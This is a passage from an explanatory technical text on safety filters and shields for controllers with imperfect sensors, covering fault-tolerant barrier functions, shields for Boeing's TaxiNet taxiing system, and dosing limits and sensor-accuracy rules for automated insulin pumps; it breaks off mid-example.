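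### Late readings

A delayed reading adds an error that grows with the robot's speed. If the camera image is 0.2 seconds old and the robot can move at up to 3 m/s, the wall may be 0.6 metres closer than the image shows. Adding this to the 0.5-metre error bound lowers the speed limit to 0.9 m/s when the measured distance is 2 metres.

The filter can subtract a smaller distance if it stores its past commands. If the robot has driven at 1.5 m/s since the camera took the image, it has covered 0.3 metres, so the filter subtracts 0.3 metres instead of 0.6 and allows 1.2 m/s. This correction requires a known delay and wheels that don't slip.

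Even short delays can make the barrier condition fail on a vehicle that balances. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) simulated a Segway that had to stay within half a metre of a point, using estimates from a Kalman filter. The ordinary condition worked at 40 updates a second but failed at 20, and also when commands took effect 30 milliseconds late. A version that allowed for the estimation error and for movement between updates kept the Segway in range. The test delayed the command rather than the reading, but with either delay, the action is applied to a later state than the one the filter used in its calculation.

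The system itself can also have delays, as in the dosing example, where a drug takes time to act. *Control Barrier Functionals* (Kiss, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) extends the barrier condition to such systems by defining the safe set over a stretch of past states instead of the present state alone.

No fixed allowance covers a camera that freezes, just as none covers the water tank's stuck gauge. A simple check can catch the freeze, because the measured distance should fall by 1.5 metres after one second at 1.5 m/s. The check misses the camera that reads 0.8 metres too far, because a constant bias doesn't affect changes in the reading.

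### Several sensors

A second sensor can reveal a constant bias. If two distance sensors read 2 and 2.8 metres, at least one is wrong, although the readings alone don't show which. The filter can use the smaller distance in front of a wall, which is safe as long as at least one sensor is right. This doesn't work at the pillar. If one sensor puts the robot on the left and the other on the right, neither direction is the cautious choice.

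In *Control Barrier Functions for Safe CPS Under Sensor Faults and Attacks*, Clark, Li and Zhang (2020) handle such conflicts for systems with more sensors. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under computer control.) The designer lists the possible fault patterns and the sensors each one affects, and the method assumes that at most one pattern occurs. For each pattern, the method runs an estimator that ignores the affected sensors, and each estimate adds its own barrier condition. If an action satisfies all these conditions, the filter can use it without knowing which sensors have failed, because at least one estimate contains no faulty data.

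If the conditions conflict, the method compares the estimates in pairs. When two of them differ by more than a threshold, it compares both with a third estimate, computed without the sensors in either pattern, and drops any estimate that differs from the third by more than half the threshold.

Suppose three sensors, A, B and C, measure how far left of the pillar's centre line the robot is. They read 0.9, 1.0 and −2.0 metres, and C is faulty. The table uses a threshold of 0.3 metres, and plain averages instead of Kalman filters.

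| Estimate | Value | Steering | Referee against "without C" | Difference from referee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without A | −0.50 | right | B alone: 1.0 | 1.50 | dropped |
| Without B | −0.55 | right | A alone: 0.9 | 1.45 | dropped |
| Without C | 0.95 | left | either of the above | 0.05 | kept |

The faulty sensor contributes to two of the three estimates, so both are wrong, and a majority vote would steer the robot the wrong way. If the noise is small enough, comparing each estimate with the referee never drops the correct one. When C is faulty, "without C" and its referees use only healthy sensors, so they stay close together. Any estimate far from "without C" must then be far from the referee too.

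A fault too small to exceed the threshold stays undetected, but the robot remains safe under these assumptions because the filter still enforces the condition from the healthy estimate. The faulty estimates only add restrictions.

Clark and colleagues prove that the system stays safe with a chosen probability, whichever of the listed patterns occurs. The proof requires that the remaining sensors can track the state when the sensors in any two patterns are excluded, and that the shape of the safe region allows a common action for estimates that agree. Ten patterns require 55 estimators. The guarantee also covers all future time, which is hard to reconcile with the Gaussian noise in their model. Such noise has no maximum, so the error will eventually exceed any fixed bound. The guarantee makes more sense for a mission of limited length.

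In the simulation, a wheeled robot had two sensors for its horizontal position and two for its vertical position. A constant error of 1 in the second vertical sensor made the robot appear farther from the forbidden region than it was. A filter that used all the sensors let the robot enter the region, while the fault-tolerant filter brought it safely to its goal. But the list of fault patterns included only the second sensor of each pair. An error in the first vertical sensor would have affected both estimates, and the guarantee would not have applied.

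Later work covers more kinds of faults. Zhang, Li and Clark add motor failures in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems under Faults and Attacks*. In *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) check position estimates against an independent laser scan of the surroundings and drop those that don't match. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems* (2024) trains a network to represent the barrier function and reports that it kept a robot safe under the faults tested, where an ordinary learned barrier failed.

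### Faults that stay hidden

All these comparisons need at least one source of information that the fault doesn't affect. With a single sensor, a plausible constant bias goes undetected, as in the wall example. Adding sensors doesn't help if they all share the fault. If three cameras look through the same dirty window, or compare their images with the same outdated map, their estimates can agree closely and all be wrong.

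If two sensors fail in the same way, the test can reject the healthy one. Suppose A works and reads 0.9 metres while B and C both read −2.0. The estimate without A is then −2.0, which matches the estimates used to check it, because those use B or C alone. The filter drops the other two estimates, and so loses all the information from A. An attacker can cause this deliberately, and ordinary faults may cause it if they share a source, such as glare or a wrong calibration file.

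When the readings fit more than one state, the filter in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) works with the set of all states that remain possible. The same approach was used for the water tank's inaccurate gauge, and it has the same weakness, which is that there may be no action that is safe for every state in the set. A four-wheeled robot can usually stop when this happens, but a Segway can't, because it needs correct tilt readings just to stand still.

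## A taxiing aircraft: shields when a camera misreads the position

The filters in the previous section need a limit on the sensor's error. When a neural network estimates position from camera images, its error may have no useful limit, because the network can mistake the edge of a runway for the centre. A designer can still measure how often the network makes each mistake. TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing supplied to researchers, steers a taxiing aircraft along the centreline and has become a test case for shields that must handle such mistakes.

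### Fifteen states and a camera

The network estimates two quantities from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between its direction and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

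A shield like the one for the water tank needs a finite list of states, so researchers divide the aircraft's position and heading into classes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses five position classes, each 3.2 metres wide, and three heading classes of about 23 degrees each, for 15 states in total. An aircraft more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course is in a 16th state, failure. This definition of "safe" is much looser than Boeing's requirement, because an aircraft 7 metres off the centreline still counts as safe.

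*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) compares the network's estimates with the true classes on 11,108 images. The network got the position right in 62% of them and the heading in 70%. The table shows how often the network reported each position, in per cent.

| True position | Images | "Far left" | "Left" | "Centre" | "Right" | "Far right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
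| Far left | 398 | 25 | 36 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 2,693 | <1 | 37 | 63 | <1 | 0 |
| Centre | 4,084 | 0 | 1 | 84 | 15 | 0 |
| Right | 3,304 | 0 | <1 | 34 | 66 | <1 |
| Far right | 629 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 40 | 36 |

The network is least accurate at the runway's edges, where mistakes matter most. When the aircraft is at the far left, the network reports "centre" 38% of the time. A shield that relies on this reading will let the aircraft turn left, off the runway.

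In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use a simple model of the aircraft's movement. At each step the controller steers left, steers right or goes straight. An aircraft that points left and goes straight moves one class to the left. If it steers left again instead, it turns too far and fails. An aircraft at the far left that points left must therefore steer right to stay safe, and one at the far right that points right must steer left.

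### Tracking every possible state

The shield of Carr and colleagues, discussed earlier with the tank gauge, keeps a list of all the states the system could be in. After each action, it replaces these with every state the action could have led to, then removes those that could not have produced the new reading. It allows an action only if every list that could result still leaves a safe way to continue.

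The shield ignores how likely each state is. Carr and colleagues use an earlier proof that these likelihoods don't matter if the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state has to be zero, because even a state with a probability of one in a million then rules out an action. The designer only needs to know which movements and readings are possible. As with the water tank, the model may include movements that never happen. But if the shield must also keep a goal reachable, the model must include all the possible movements and no others.

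Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six tasks in small grid worlds, such as crossing a maze with hidden traps. The agent broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without the shield, and in none with it. Giving the agent the list of possible states but no shield did not make it safe. When they switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, the agent committed 1,867 violations during training. Phasing the shield out gradually reduced this to 27, so an agent can learn much, though not all, of what the shield enforces.

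This approach works less well on TaxiNet. The table shows that a reading of "centre" can come from any of the five positions, and the same data show that a reading of "straight" can come from any of the three headings, so the two readings together rule out nothing. The aircraft could be at the far left and pointing left, or at the far right and pointing right, and no action is safe in both states. Past readings can shorten the list of possible states, but Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, found no list from which this shield could guarantee safety. In their tests, 91% of the runs ended in a stuck state.

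The list can also be too short. In 398 images taken from the far left, the network never reported "right", but a mistake that occurs in 0.75% of images has a 5% chance of not appearing in a sample that size. If the designer treats this mistake as impossible and it happens, the shield deletes the true state from its list and the proof no longer applies.

### Conformal prediction and its calibration data

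Scarbro and colleagues shorten the list by using conformal prediction to leave out unlikely states. Conformal prediction turns the network's single estimate into a set of estimates that contains the truth with a chosen probability. It needs calibration data, which are labelled images the network did not see in training.

In a common version, each calibration image gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A high score means a bad mistake. Suppose there are 99 calibration images and the designer wants 95% confidence. The program takes the 95th smallest score, say 0.8. For a new image, the set then contains every class to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the network gives 55% to "centre", 30% to "left" and less than 20% to everything else, the set is "centre" and "left".

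The 95% follows from an argument about ranks. The calibration images and the new image must be exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It exceeds the 95th calibration score only if it has one of the top five ranks, which happens 5% of the time. The argument doesn't depend on how good the network is, but a bad network produces large sets.

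The conformal shield starts from an ordinary shield, computed as if the sensor were perfect, and allows an action only if the ordinary shield allows it for every state in the predicted set. If the set contains the true state, a shield with a perfect sensor would also allow any action that the conformal shield allows.

It doesn't follow that each action is safe with 95% probability. Scarbro and colleagues collected their images by placing a simulated robot at random on a simulated taxiway, and used 15% of the 5,500 images for calibration. But the shielded robot's positions depend on the controller, the shield and earlier misreadings, so its images are not exchangeable with the calibration images.

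Suppose 90% of the calibration images come from the middle of the taxiway, where the sets contain the truth 98% of the time, and 10% come from the edges, where they do so only 68% of the time. The average is 95%. If the shielded robot spends half its time near the edges, the average falls to 83%, although neither the network nor the camera has changed. (If it stays in the middle, the average rises.)

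Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest that the designer could run the shielded robot, collect new calibration images from the places it visits, recalibrate, and repeat. But each recalibration changes the shield, which changes where the robot goes, so it isn't clear that the process converges. They leave this question to future work.

In the example, the controller causes a shift in how often the aircraft is in each state, but not in how often the network misreads a given state. A shift in the sensor, such as from rain on the lens or a move to an airport with different markings, changes the misreading rates themselves. Either kind of shift can invalidate the guarantee of basic conformal prediction.

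Scarbro and colleagues compared the conformal shield, at confidence levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, with an ordinary shield that relies on the network's best guess. They calculated the probability of failing or getting stuck over up to 30 steps. Higher confidence led to fewer failures but also to larger sets of states, which are less likely to share an allowed action. With the ordinary shield, the robot never got stuck, because some action was always allowed. With the conformal shield at 95% confidence, it got stuck less often than at the higher levels and completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. At the higher levels it completed fewer, because it was very likely to get stuck. Some of the reduction in failures at those levels came from runs ending early.

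### How a small risk per step adds up

The same paper proves what a shield can guarantee over a whole run if the sensor is perfect. The shield calculates each action's risk over a fixed number of steps, as the probabilistic shields for the water tank do, and allows the action only if this risk is at most p. The total risk over n steps is then at most

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The proof works step by step:

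1. The system starts in a safe state where the shield allows at least one action.
2. An allowed action leads straight to failure with probability at most p, because an immediate failure is one of the failures that the shield counts. The next state is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − p.
3. If the shield allows some action in that state too, step 2 applies again, whatever happened before. The probability of getting through n steps safely is at least (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times.

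With a per-step risk p of 1%, the bound over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the total risk below 1%, the designer has to set p to about 0.01%.

The true risk can be as high as the bound. Suppose a controller always has a choice between an action with no risk and one that fails 1% of the time. No matter how far ahead the shield looks, it puts the risk of the second action at 1%, because it calculates risk as if the controller will take the risk-free action from then on. A controller that takes the risky action 100 times in a row has a 63% chance of failing. Looking further ahead can make a particular system safer, but it doesn't improve the general bound.

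Step 3 assumes that the system never gets stuck in a state where the shield allows no action. Suppose a robot can only move forwards along a corridor that ends in a drop, and its shield looks three steps ahead. When the drop is four steps away, the shield allows the robot to move forwards. After that step, moving forwards is certain to end in a fall within three steps, so the shield allows nothing. The theorem covers only actions that the shield allows, so it gives no bound on what happens next. Scarbro and colleagues construct a system in which a shielded controller is almost certain to get stuck, which shows that there is no general limit on the probability of getting stuck. They consider the assumption reasonable for systems that can stop or hand over to a person.

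A threshold set relative to the safest action, like the one Jansen and colleagues used for Pac-Man, gives no such bound. It always allows the safest action, however risky, so there is no fixed p to put into the formula.

The bound guarantees little in the taxiing experiment. It requires a perfect sensor, and the experiment used risk ceilings of 10%, 20% and 30% per step. Even with a perfect sensor, a 10% ceiling allows a total risk of 96% over 30 steps. The ceiling could not go much lower, because the model includes wind and faulty steering, which make the aircraft do something other than what the controller chose one time in ten. An aircraft that already points left has at least a 5% chance of turning further left and failing, whatever the controller does.

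### A range for every misreading rate

Scarbro and Mangal keep the probabilities that the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues discards. ("Support" is the mathematical term for the set of states whose probability is above zero.) Their shield works with a belief, which gives a probability for each possible true state, based on past actions and readings. If the misreading rates are known, the update after each step is Bayes' rule:

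new belief in s = y(s) Z(o | s) / sum of y Z over all states,

where y(s) is the probability of state s after the action but before the reading, and Z(o | s) is the probability of the reading o in state s.

The rates in the table are estimates from a limited number of images. The network reported "centre" for 152 of the 398 images from the far left, or 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 43%. Scarbro and Mangal compute such an interval for every combination of state and reading. They then consider every belief that is possible if each rate can lie anywhere in its interval, which gives a set of beliefs instead of just one.

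Tracking this set exactly takes too much computation, because its shape becomes more complicated with every reading. The shield instead stores a lowest and a highest probability for each state, which together form a box around the set. After each step it finds the new limits by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Two parts of Bayes' rule are not linear:

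- The rule multiplies two unknowns, y and Z. The program replaces the exact product with linear inequalities that every possible product satisfies. The box may become too large as a result, but never too small.
- The rule divides by a sum. Rescaling all the variables so that the sum becomes a constant removes the division without changing the answer.

For each action, the shield then finds the belief in the box under which a shield with a perfect sensor would be least likely to allow the action. It allows the action only if that probability is at least β.

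Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with two states. The system stays in whichever state it is in, and the belief in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A reading arrives that has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The new belief in state 1 is lowest when the old belief is at its lowest, the reading is as unlikely as possible in state 1, and it is as likely as possible in state 2:

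(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.54.

The opposite choices give the highest value:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 27/31 ≈ 0.87.

If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it for β = 0.5 and blocks it for β = 0.6. A shield that uses the midpoint of each range would calculate a single belief of 0.73 and allow the action in both cases.

### The training data and the single action

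The guarantee contains two probabilities. One, λ, is the probability that the labelled images are representative enough for every interval to contain the true rate. The designer collects these images only once, so if the sample is misleading, the intervals stay wrong for as long as the shield is in use.

A high λ requires wide intervals. With 16 states and 16 readings, there are 256 rates. If each interval had a 5% chance of missing the true rate, about 13 of them would be wrong on average. To be 95% sure that all 256 are right, without assuming anything about how the errors are related, the designer has to limit each interval's chance of missing to 0.02%.

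The other probability, β, applies to each action, provided that the intervals are right. The risk of up to 1 − β returns at every step. Scarbro and Mangal combine the two in a theorem: with probability at least λ over the training data, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ,

where γ is the lowest probability that an action stays inside the safe set when a shield with a perfect sensor allows it. In all four of their test problems γ is 1, so the bound is the one proved above with p = 1 − β. It also shares the assumption that the shield always allows something. With β = 0.95, the guaranteed probability of 20 safe steps is only 36%, and a guarantee of 99% would require β = 0.9995.

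This theorem still holds when the controller changes how often the aircraft visits each state, because it uses a separate misreading rate for each one. But the states are coarse: "centre" covers everything within 1.6 metres of the centreline, and the network may well misread an aircraft at 1.5 metres more often than one at zero. A controller that tends to keep the aircraft near the edge of a class would then change the misreading rate for that class, even with the same camera.

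Scarbro and Mangal also present the intervals as protection against changes in the misreading rates. The intervals protect only against changes small enough to stay inside them, and their width depends on the number of images, not on the weather. At the centre, 84% of 4,084 readings were correct, and a 95% interval for that rate extends only about one percentage point either way. If a dirty lens lowers the rate to 70%, the guarantee no longer applies. Collecting more images on clear days narrows the intervals, so they cover even smaller changes.

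### Results on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield in simulation with a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning. When the shield blocked the controller's choice, they substituted a random allowed action. If the shield allowed no actions, the run ended as stuck. Besides TaxiNet, they tested the shield on a grid with obstacles (Obstacle), a cart that balances a pole (CartPole), and a grid on which a vehicle must not run out of fuel (Refuel). They hid the fuel and crash signals in Refuel because the controller otherwise solved it almost perfectly without a shield.

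They compared the interval shield with the support-based shield and three simpler designs. The single-belief shield uses one best estimate for each misreading rate. The sampling shield tries many possible rates instead of computing the worst case, so it may miss the most dangerous belief. The memoryless shield uses only the latest reading. The table shows the percentages of 200 runs that failed and that got stuck, in that order. For each shield with an adjustable threshold, it shows results for the value of β that gave the fewest failures.

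| Benchmark | States / readings | Interval | Sampling | Single belief | Support-based | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, 20 steps | 16 / 16 | 25.5, 21.5 | 26.5, 26.5 | 35.5, 15.5 | 9, 91 | 8.5, 91.5 |
| Obstacle, 25 steps | 50 / 3 | 5.5, 80.5 | 8.5, 86 | 16, 52.5 | 1, 99 | 1, 99 |
| CartPole, 15 steps | 82 / 82 | too slow | 0.5, 0 | 1.5, 0 | 1.5, 0 | 1.5, 0 |
| Refuel, 30 steps | 344 / 29 | too slow | 0, 100 | 0, 84 | too large | 0, 97.5 |

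In CartPole, each reading almost identifies the state, so all the shields that could run did about equally well and the extra computation was unnecessary. In Obstacle, 50 states share three readings, and the support-based and memoryless shields blocked nearly every action. The interval shield completed 14% of its runs and the single-belief shield completed 31.5%.

With the interval shield, about a quarter of the TaxiNet runs failed within 20 steps. That is fewer than with the single-belief shield, but still unacceptable for an aircraft. At the table's threshold of β = 0.9, the theorem guarantees only that at least 12% of runs avoid failure, while 74.5% actually did.

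The interval shield's advantage over the single-belief shield is also less certain than it looks in the table. Each figure is the best result from nine thresholds, and the best threshold was chosen using the same runs that produced the figure. The interval shield's failure rate on TaxiNet rose from 25.5% to 34% when β rose from 0.9 to 0.95, although a stricter threshold should reduce failures. This may be due to chance, or to the random replacement actions, which a stricter shield uses more often. In a separate set of runs with different interval widths and the least favourable misreading rates the researchers could find, the best failure rates were 27% for the interval shield and 29.5% for the single-belief shield. The single-belief shield got stuck in 0.5% of those runs, and the interval shield in 19.5%.

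If the designer chooses the threshold to complete as many runs as possible, the simpler shields usually do better. The single-belief shield completed 63% of the TaxiNet runs, compared with 53% for the interval shield. In Refuel, the memoryless shield completed 97% of runs and failed in 3%. Which result is better depends on what happens after the shield blocks every action. A taxiing aircraft can usually brake and wait for a person, so getting stuck may do little more than delay it. None of these experiments simulates that fallback.

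A further test compared the conformal shield with the others on TaxiNet, using the simulated images from the earlier paper. At 99.5% confidence, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. The interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. At 95% confidence, the conformal shield never got stuck, but it failed in 75% of runs. The conformal shield uses only the latest image and treats all the states in its set alike, so it can't use earlier readings that make one of them unlikely.

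All the misreading rates in the main tests, including the unfavourable ones, lay inside the intervals, so the tests show how the interval shield performs when its main assumption holds. The tests did not include fog, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar runway.

### Limits of scale

On TaxiNet, the interval shield took 83 milliseconds per decision on average, compared with 21 milliseconds for the sampling shield and 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield. Each update of the interval shield solves at least one linear program per stored limit, and the programs grow with the number of states. With 82 states, the interval shield was too slow to use. The sampling shield still worked with 344 states, at 0.4 seconds per decision, but it has no proof of safety.

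The box around the possible beliefs also makes the shield somewhat more restrictive. On TaxiNet, the interval shield's worst-case probability for an action was on average about 0.05 lower than the worst case found by sampling under the same assumptions. So with β = 0.9, the shield may block an action whose true worst case is 0.94.

The support-based shield has to examine every list of possible states that could arise, and Refuel had too many. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses smaller shields that cap the length of the list. For the conformal shield, the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of classes, although a program can wait until a set occurs before working out its allowed actions.

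None of the three shields handles a continuous position directly. Finer classes would describe the runway better, but they would add states and leave fewer images for each state, which would widen the intervals. Coarse classes need a separate bound on the difference between the model and the real aircraft. Scarbro and Mangal note that methods for computing such a bound exist, but their guarantee does not include one.

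## Insulin pumps on the market: fixed dosing limits, and recalls after false readings

A taxiing aircraft can brake when its shield allows no action. An insulin pump can also stop, but this is a safe fallback only for a limited time, because a person with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin and can fall ill within hours if the pump stays off.

Pumps that adjust insulin automatically enforce hard limits on doses in everyday use. Their controllers predict glucose and follow rules that the manufacturer fixed before sale, rather than using reinforcement learning. Learned dosing policies have mostly run on simulated patients. The record of these pumps is therefore evidence about sensors, limits and fallbacks, which a learned controller would also need, but not about learning.

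### A pump can withhold insulin but not take it back

An automated system has a continuous glucose monitor, a pump, and software that calculates how much insulin the pump delivers. According to MedTech Dive, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a separate category for each part, so one company's software can work with another's monitor.

The pump delivers insulin under the skin in two ways. Basal insulin is a slow background flow that balances the glucose released by the liver. A bolus is a larger dose given all at once, for a meal or to correct high glucose. In a hybrid system, the software adjusts the basal flow and may add corrections, but the user still enters meals. A fully automated system doesn't require the user to enter meals.

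Insulin on board is insulin that the pump has delivered but that has not yet acted. Suppose, as in the first dosing example, that one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL and the level must not fall below 70. A person at 130 mg/dL has an extra 1.5 units on board from a recent bolus and eats nothing. Those units will lower the level by 75, to 55. Stopping the basal flow raises glucose, but only as the earlier insulin wears off. If the bolus acts mostly within the next hour, stopping the flow comes too late, and only food or glucagon (a hormone that raises glucose) can prevent the low. The person is then already outside the safe set, as the car was when it was too close to the wall.

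Too much insulin also causes harm faster than too little. An overdose can make a person lose consciousness before anyone notices a problem, while too little insulin raises glucose over hours and can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. For this reason, the simplest automatic limit only stops the pump.

### The limits in the software

Medtronic's MiniMed 630G pump has a limit of this kind. Innolitics' *MiniMed 630G System*, an entry in a database of FDA decisions, describes a function that suspends insulin for up to two hours when the glucose reading falls below a preset threshold. In safety-filter terms, the function replaces the user's set basal rate with zero.

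A predictive limit stops the pump earlier than a limit on the current reading. Suppose the reading is 110 mg/dL and falling by 1.5 mg/dL per minute. At that rate, it would reach 65 in half an hour, so a pump that stops when the half-hour prediction is below 70 stops now. A pump that waits for the reading itself to fall below 70 stops 27 minutes later, and the insulin it delivers in the meantime continues to lower glucose after it stops.

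Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ also uses predictions, but it can increase insulin as well as stop it. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Control-IQ Technology* describes it as software that controls a compatible pump using readings from a compatible monitor. The current version, Control-IQ+, looks 30 minutes ahead, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared*, and adjusts insulin every five minutes. The intended use in Innolitics' *Control-IQ Technology* gives the outline of its rules:

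- On the basis of current readings and predicted values, the software raises, lowers or suspends the basal flow.
- If it predicts a value above a set threshold, it can also deliver a correction bolus.

A limit that only stops the pump can't make it deliver more insulin than the user has programmed. If the glucose monitor reads too high, the limit can fail to stop the pump when it should, but the pump does no more harm than one without a sensor. If the software can also add insulin, a reading that is too high can cause an overdose.

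Designers can limit that risk by capping the size of a dose and the total insulin on board. Suppose the software aims for 110 mg/dL. For a reading of 230, it calculates a dose of (230 − 110) / 50 = 2.4 units. If 1.5 units are still on board, it subtracts them, leaving 0.9 units. A cap of 2 units on board reduces the dose further, to 0.5.

If the monitor shows 400 when the true level is 150, and no insulin from earlier doses is still active, the calculation gives 5.8 units, a severe overdose. The cap reduces the dose to 2 units, which lowers the level to 50. That is still dangerously low, but the person has a much better chance of correcting it with food.

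The cap works without the glucose sensor, because the pump calculates insulin on board from its own record of doses. Whatever the monitor shows, the extra insulin can lower glucose by at most 100 mg/dL, provided the person is no more sensitive than assumed and hasn't injected insulin separately. But a large meal may need 6 units, so a cap that makes every sensor error harmless would also block ordinary meal doses. A hybrid system can avoid this by using a tight cap for automatic doses and a looser one for doses the user requests.

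If the signal from the monitor disappears, the software has no glucose readings to act on, and the pump can return to a basal rate that the user programmed in advance. The pump also uses this rate when users switch the automation off, as Tandem told some of them to do in a recall recorded in FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025). The rate suits an ordinary night, but the pump keeps delivering insulin at that rate even if glucose is already low.

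### What the trials measured

Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) tested an automatic stop on insulin delivery in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*. They randomly assigned 247 people with type 1 diabetes and a history of low glucose at night to use a pump and monitor with or without the automatic stop. Over three months, a measure that combines the depth and duration of night-time lows was 37.5% smaller in the group with the stop. Average glucose, estimated from a blood test, changed about equally in both groups. Four people had a severe low, all in the group without the stop, but that is too few to prove much.

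The pumps stopped for the full two hours 1,438 times at night. The average reading afterwards was 92.6 mg/dL, and nobody in the trial developed ketoacidosis. This is good evidence that a two-hour stop is usually safe, even if some of the stops were unnecessary. But the standard deviation was 40.7 mg/dL, so some people were probably still low when the insulin resumed. The main result also came from the same kind of sensor that controlled the pump, so a low that the sensor missed would not have stopped the pump or counted in the results.

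Control-IQ's original approval rested on a randomised trial with 168 participants, according to Muoio, a health-technology reporter. MedTech Dive reports that people who used the system had glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for an average of 71% of the time (their "time in range"), or about 17 hours a day. Their glucose was outside that range for the other seven hours, even though the software applied its rules every few minutes. The hard limits in these systems restrict doses but do not guarantee a glucose level, because meals, exercise and illness can change glucose faster than insulin can.

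Tandem Diabetes Care, which sells the system, has announced results from two more recent trials. The first enrolled more than 300 adults with type 2 diabetes and measured HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. HbA1c fell by 0.9 percentage points in the group using Control-IQ+ and by 0.3 points in the group that kept its usual insulin regimen. Both groups wore a glucose monitor, so the monitor alone doesn't explain the difference, and the blood test doesn't depend on the monitor's accuracy. The company reports low rates of hypoglycaemia and no ketoacidosis.

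The second trial enrolled pregnant women with type 1 diabetes. Control-IQ users spent 12.6 percentage points more of their time, or about three more hours a day, in the pregnancy target range of 63 to 140 mg/dL than women who continued their usual treatment. Tandem calls the system a hybrid, so these results are not evidence for full automation, in which the software would have to recognise every meal from the readings alone.

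### How wrong a monitor may be

A monitor that sends readings to an automated pump must meet the accuracy requirements in FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022), codified as section 862.1355 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. The manufacturer compares the monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. The table shows the main requirements for adults.

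| Monitor reading | Smaller error | Larger error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | more than 85% within 15 mg/dL | more than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | more than 70% within 15% | more than 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | more than 80% within 15% | more than 99% within 40% |

Across the whole range, more than 87% of readings must also be within 20% of the blood value. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval must exceed each percentage in the table, so the share measured in the study has to be slightly higher. With 1,000 independent readings, for example, about 72.4% would have to be within 15% to show that the true share is above 70%.

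Nearly 15% of the monitor's low readings may be off by more than 15 mg/dL, and nearly 2% by more than 40 mg/dL. The true level can therefore occasionally be above 100 mg/dL when the monitor shows 60.

The rows sort the data by the monitor's reading, not by the true level, so the first row limits false lows but does not cover lows that the monitor misses. If the true level is 65 and the monitor shows 105, the error belongs in the middle row. The error is 62% of the true value, and fewer than 1% of readings in that row may be off by more than 40%. A reading of 90 would be off by 38%, so only the looser limits, on the share of errors above 15% or 20%, restrict misses of that size.

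In the study, the blood value must never be above 180 when the monitor reads below 70, or below 70 when the monitor reads above 180. These rules exclude the worst errors but still allow large ones when the blood value is between 70 and 180.

Even the 40% limits don't give a safety filter a firm error bound, because up to 1% of readings can fall outside them. If a reading of 130 mg/dL is within 40% of the true value, the true value is between 93 and 217 mg/dL. Using 93 as the lowest true level reduces the dose allowed in the first dosing example from 0.8 to about 0.46 units.

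The percentages also pool all the study's readings. If one sensor in 200 were badly wrong all the time, only about 0.5% of the readings would be badly wrong, so a rule about the average sensor gives little protection to the person wearing the faulty one.

Predictive software needs an accurate trend as well as an accurate level. The regulation allows at most 1% of readings to show a rise of more than 1 mg/dL per minute when blood glucose is falling by more than 2. Suppose the level is 110 mg/dL and falling by 2.1 per minute, but the monitor shows a rise of 1.1. The software predicts 143 in half an hour, while the true level is on course for 47. If the monitor showed no change, the software would predict 110, which is also dangerously wrong, but this error doesn't count towards the 1%.

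Manufacturers must also show that accuracy is consistent for as long as the sensor is worn, and that gaps in the data don't prevent connected devices from working as intended. They need factory controls to ensure that the sensors they sell perform as well as those in the study, and the largest recall described below began with a problem on a production line.

### Two wrong readings

The following examples use invented numbers. The pump delivers 1 unit of basal insulin an hour and stops when the glucose reading falls below 70 mg/dL. The person eats nothing, and the basal insulin exactly offsets the glucose the liver releases.

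In the first example, the true level is 95 and the monitor reads 65, so the pump stops unnecessarily. The effect depends on the kind of fault. If the monitor always reads 30 too low, the reading rises with the true level, and the pump starts again once the true level passes 100. The person's glucose runs a little high, which does no great harm in one night.

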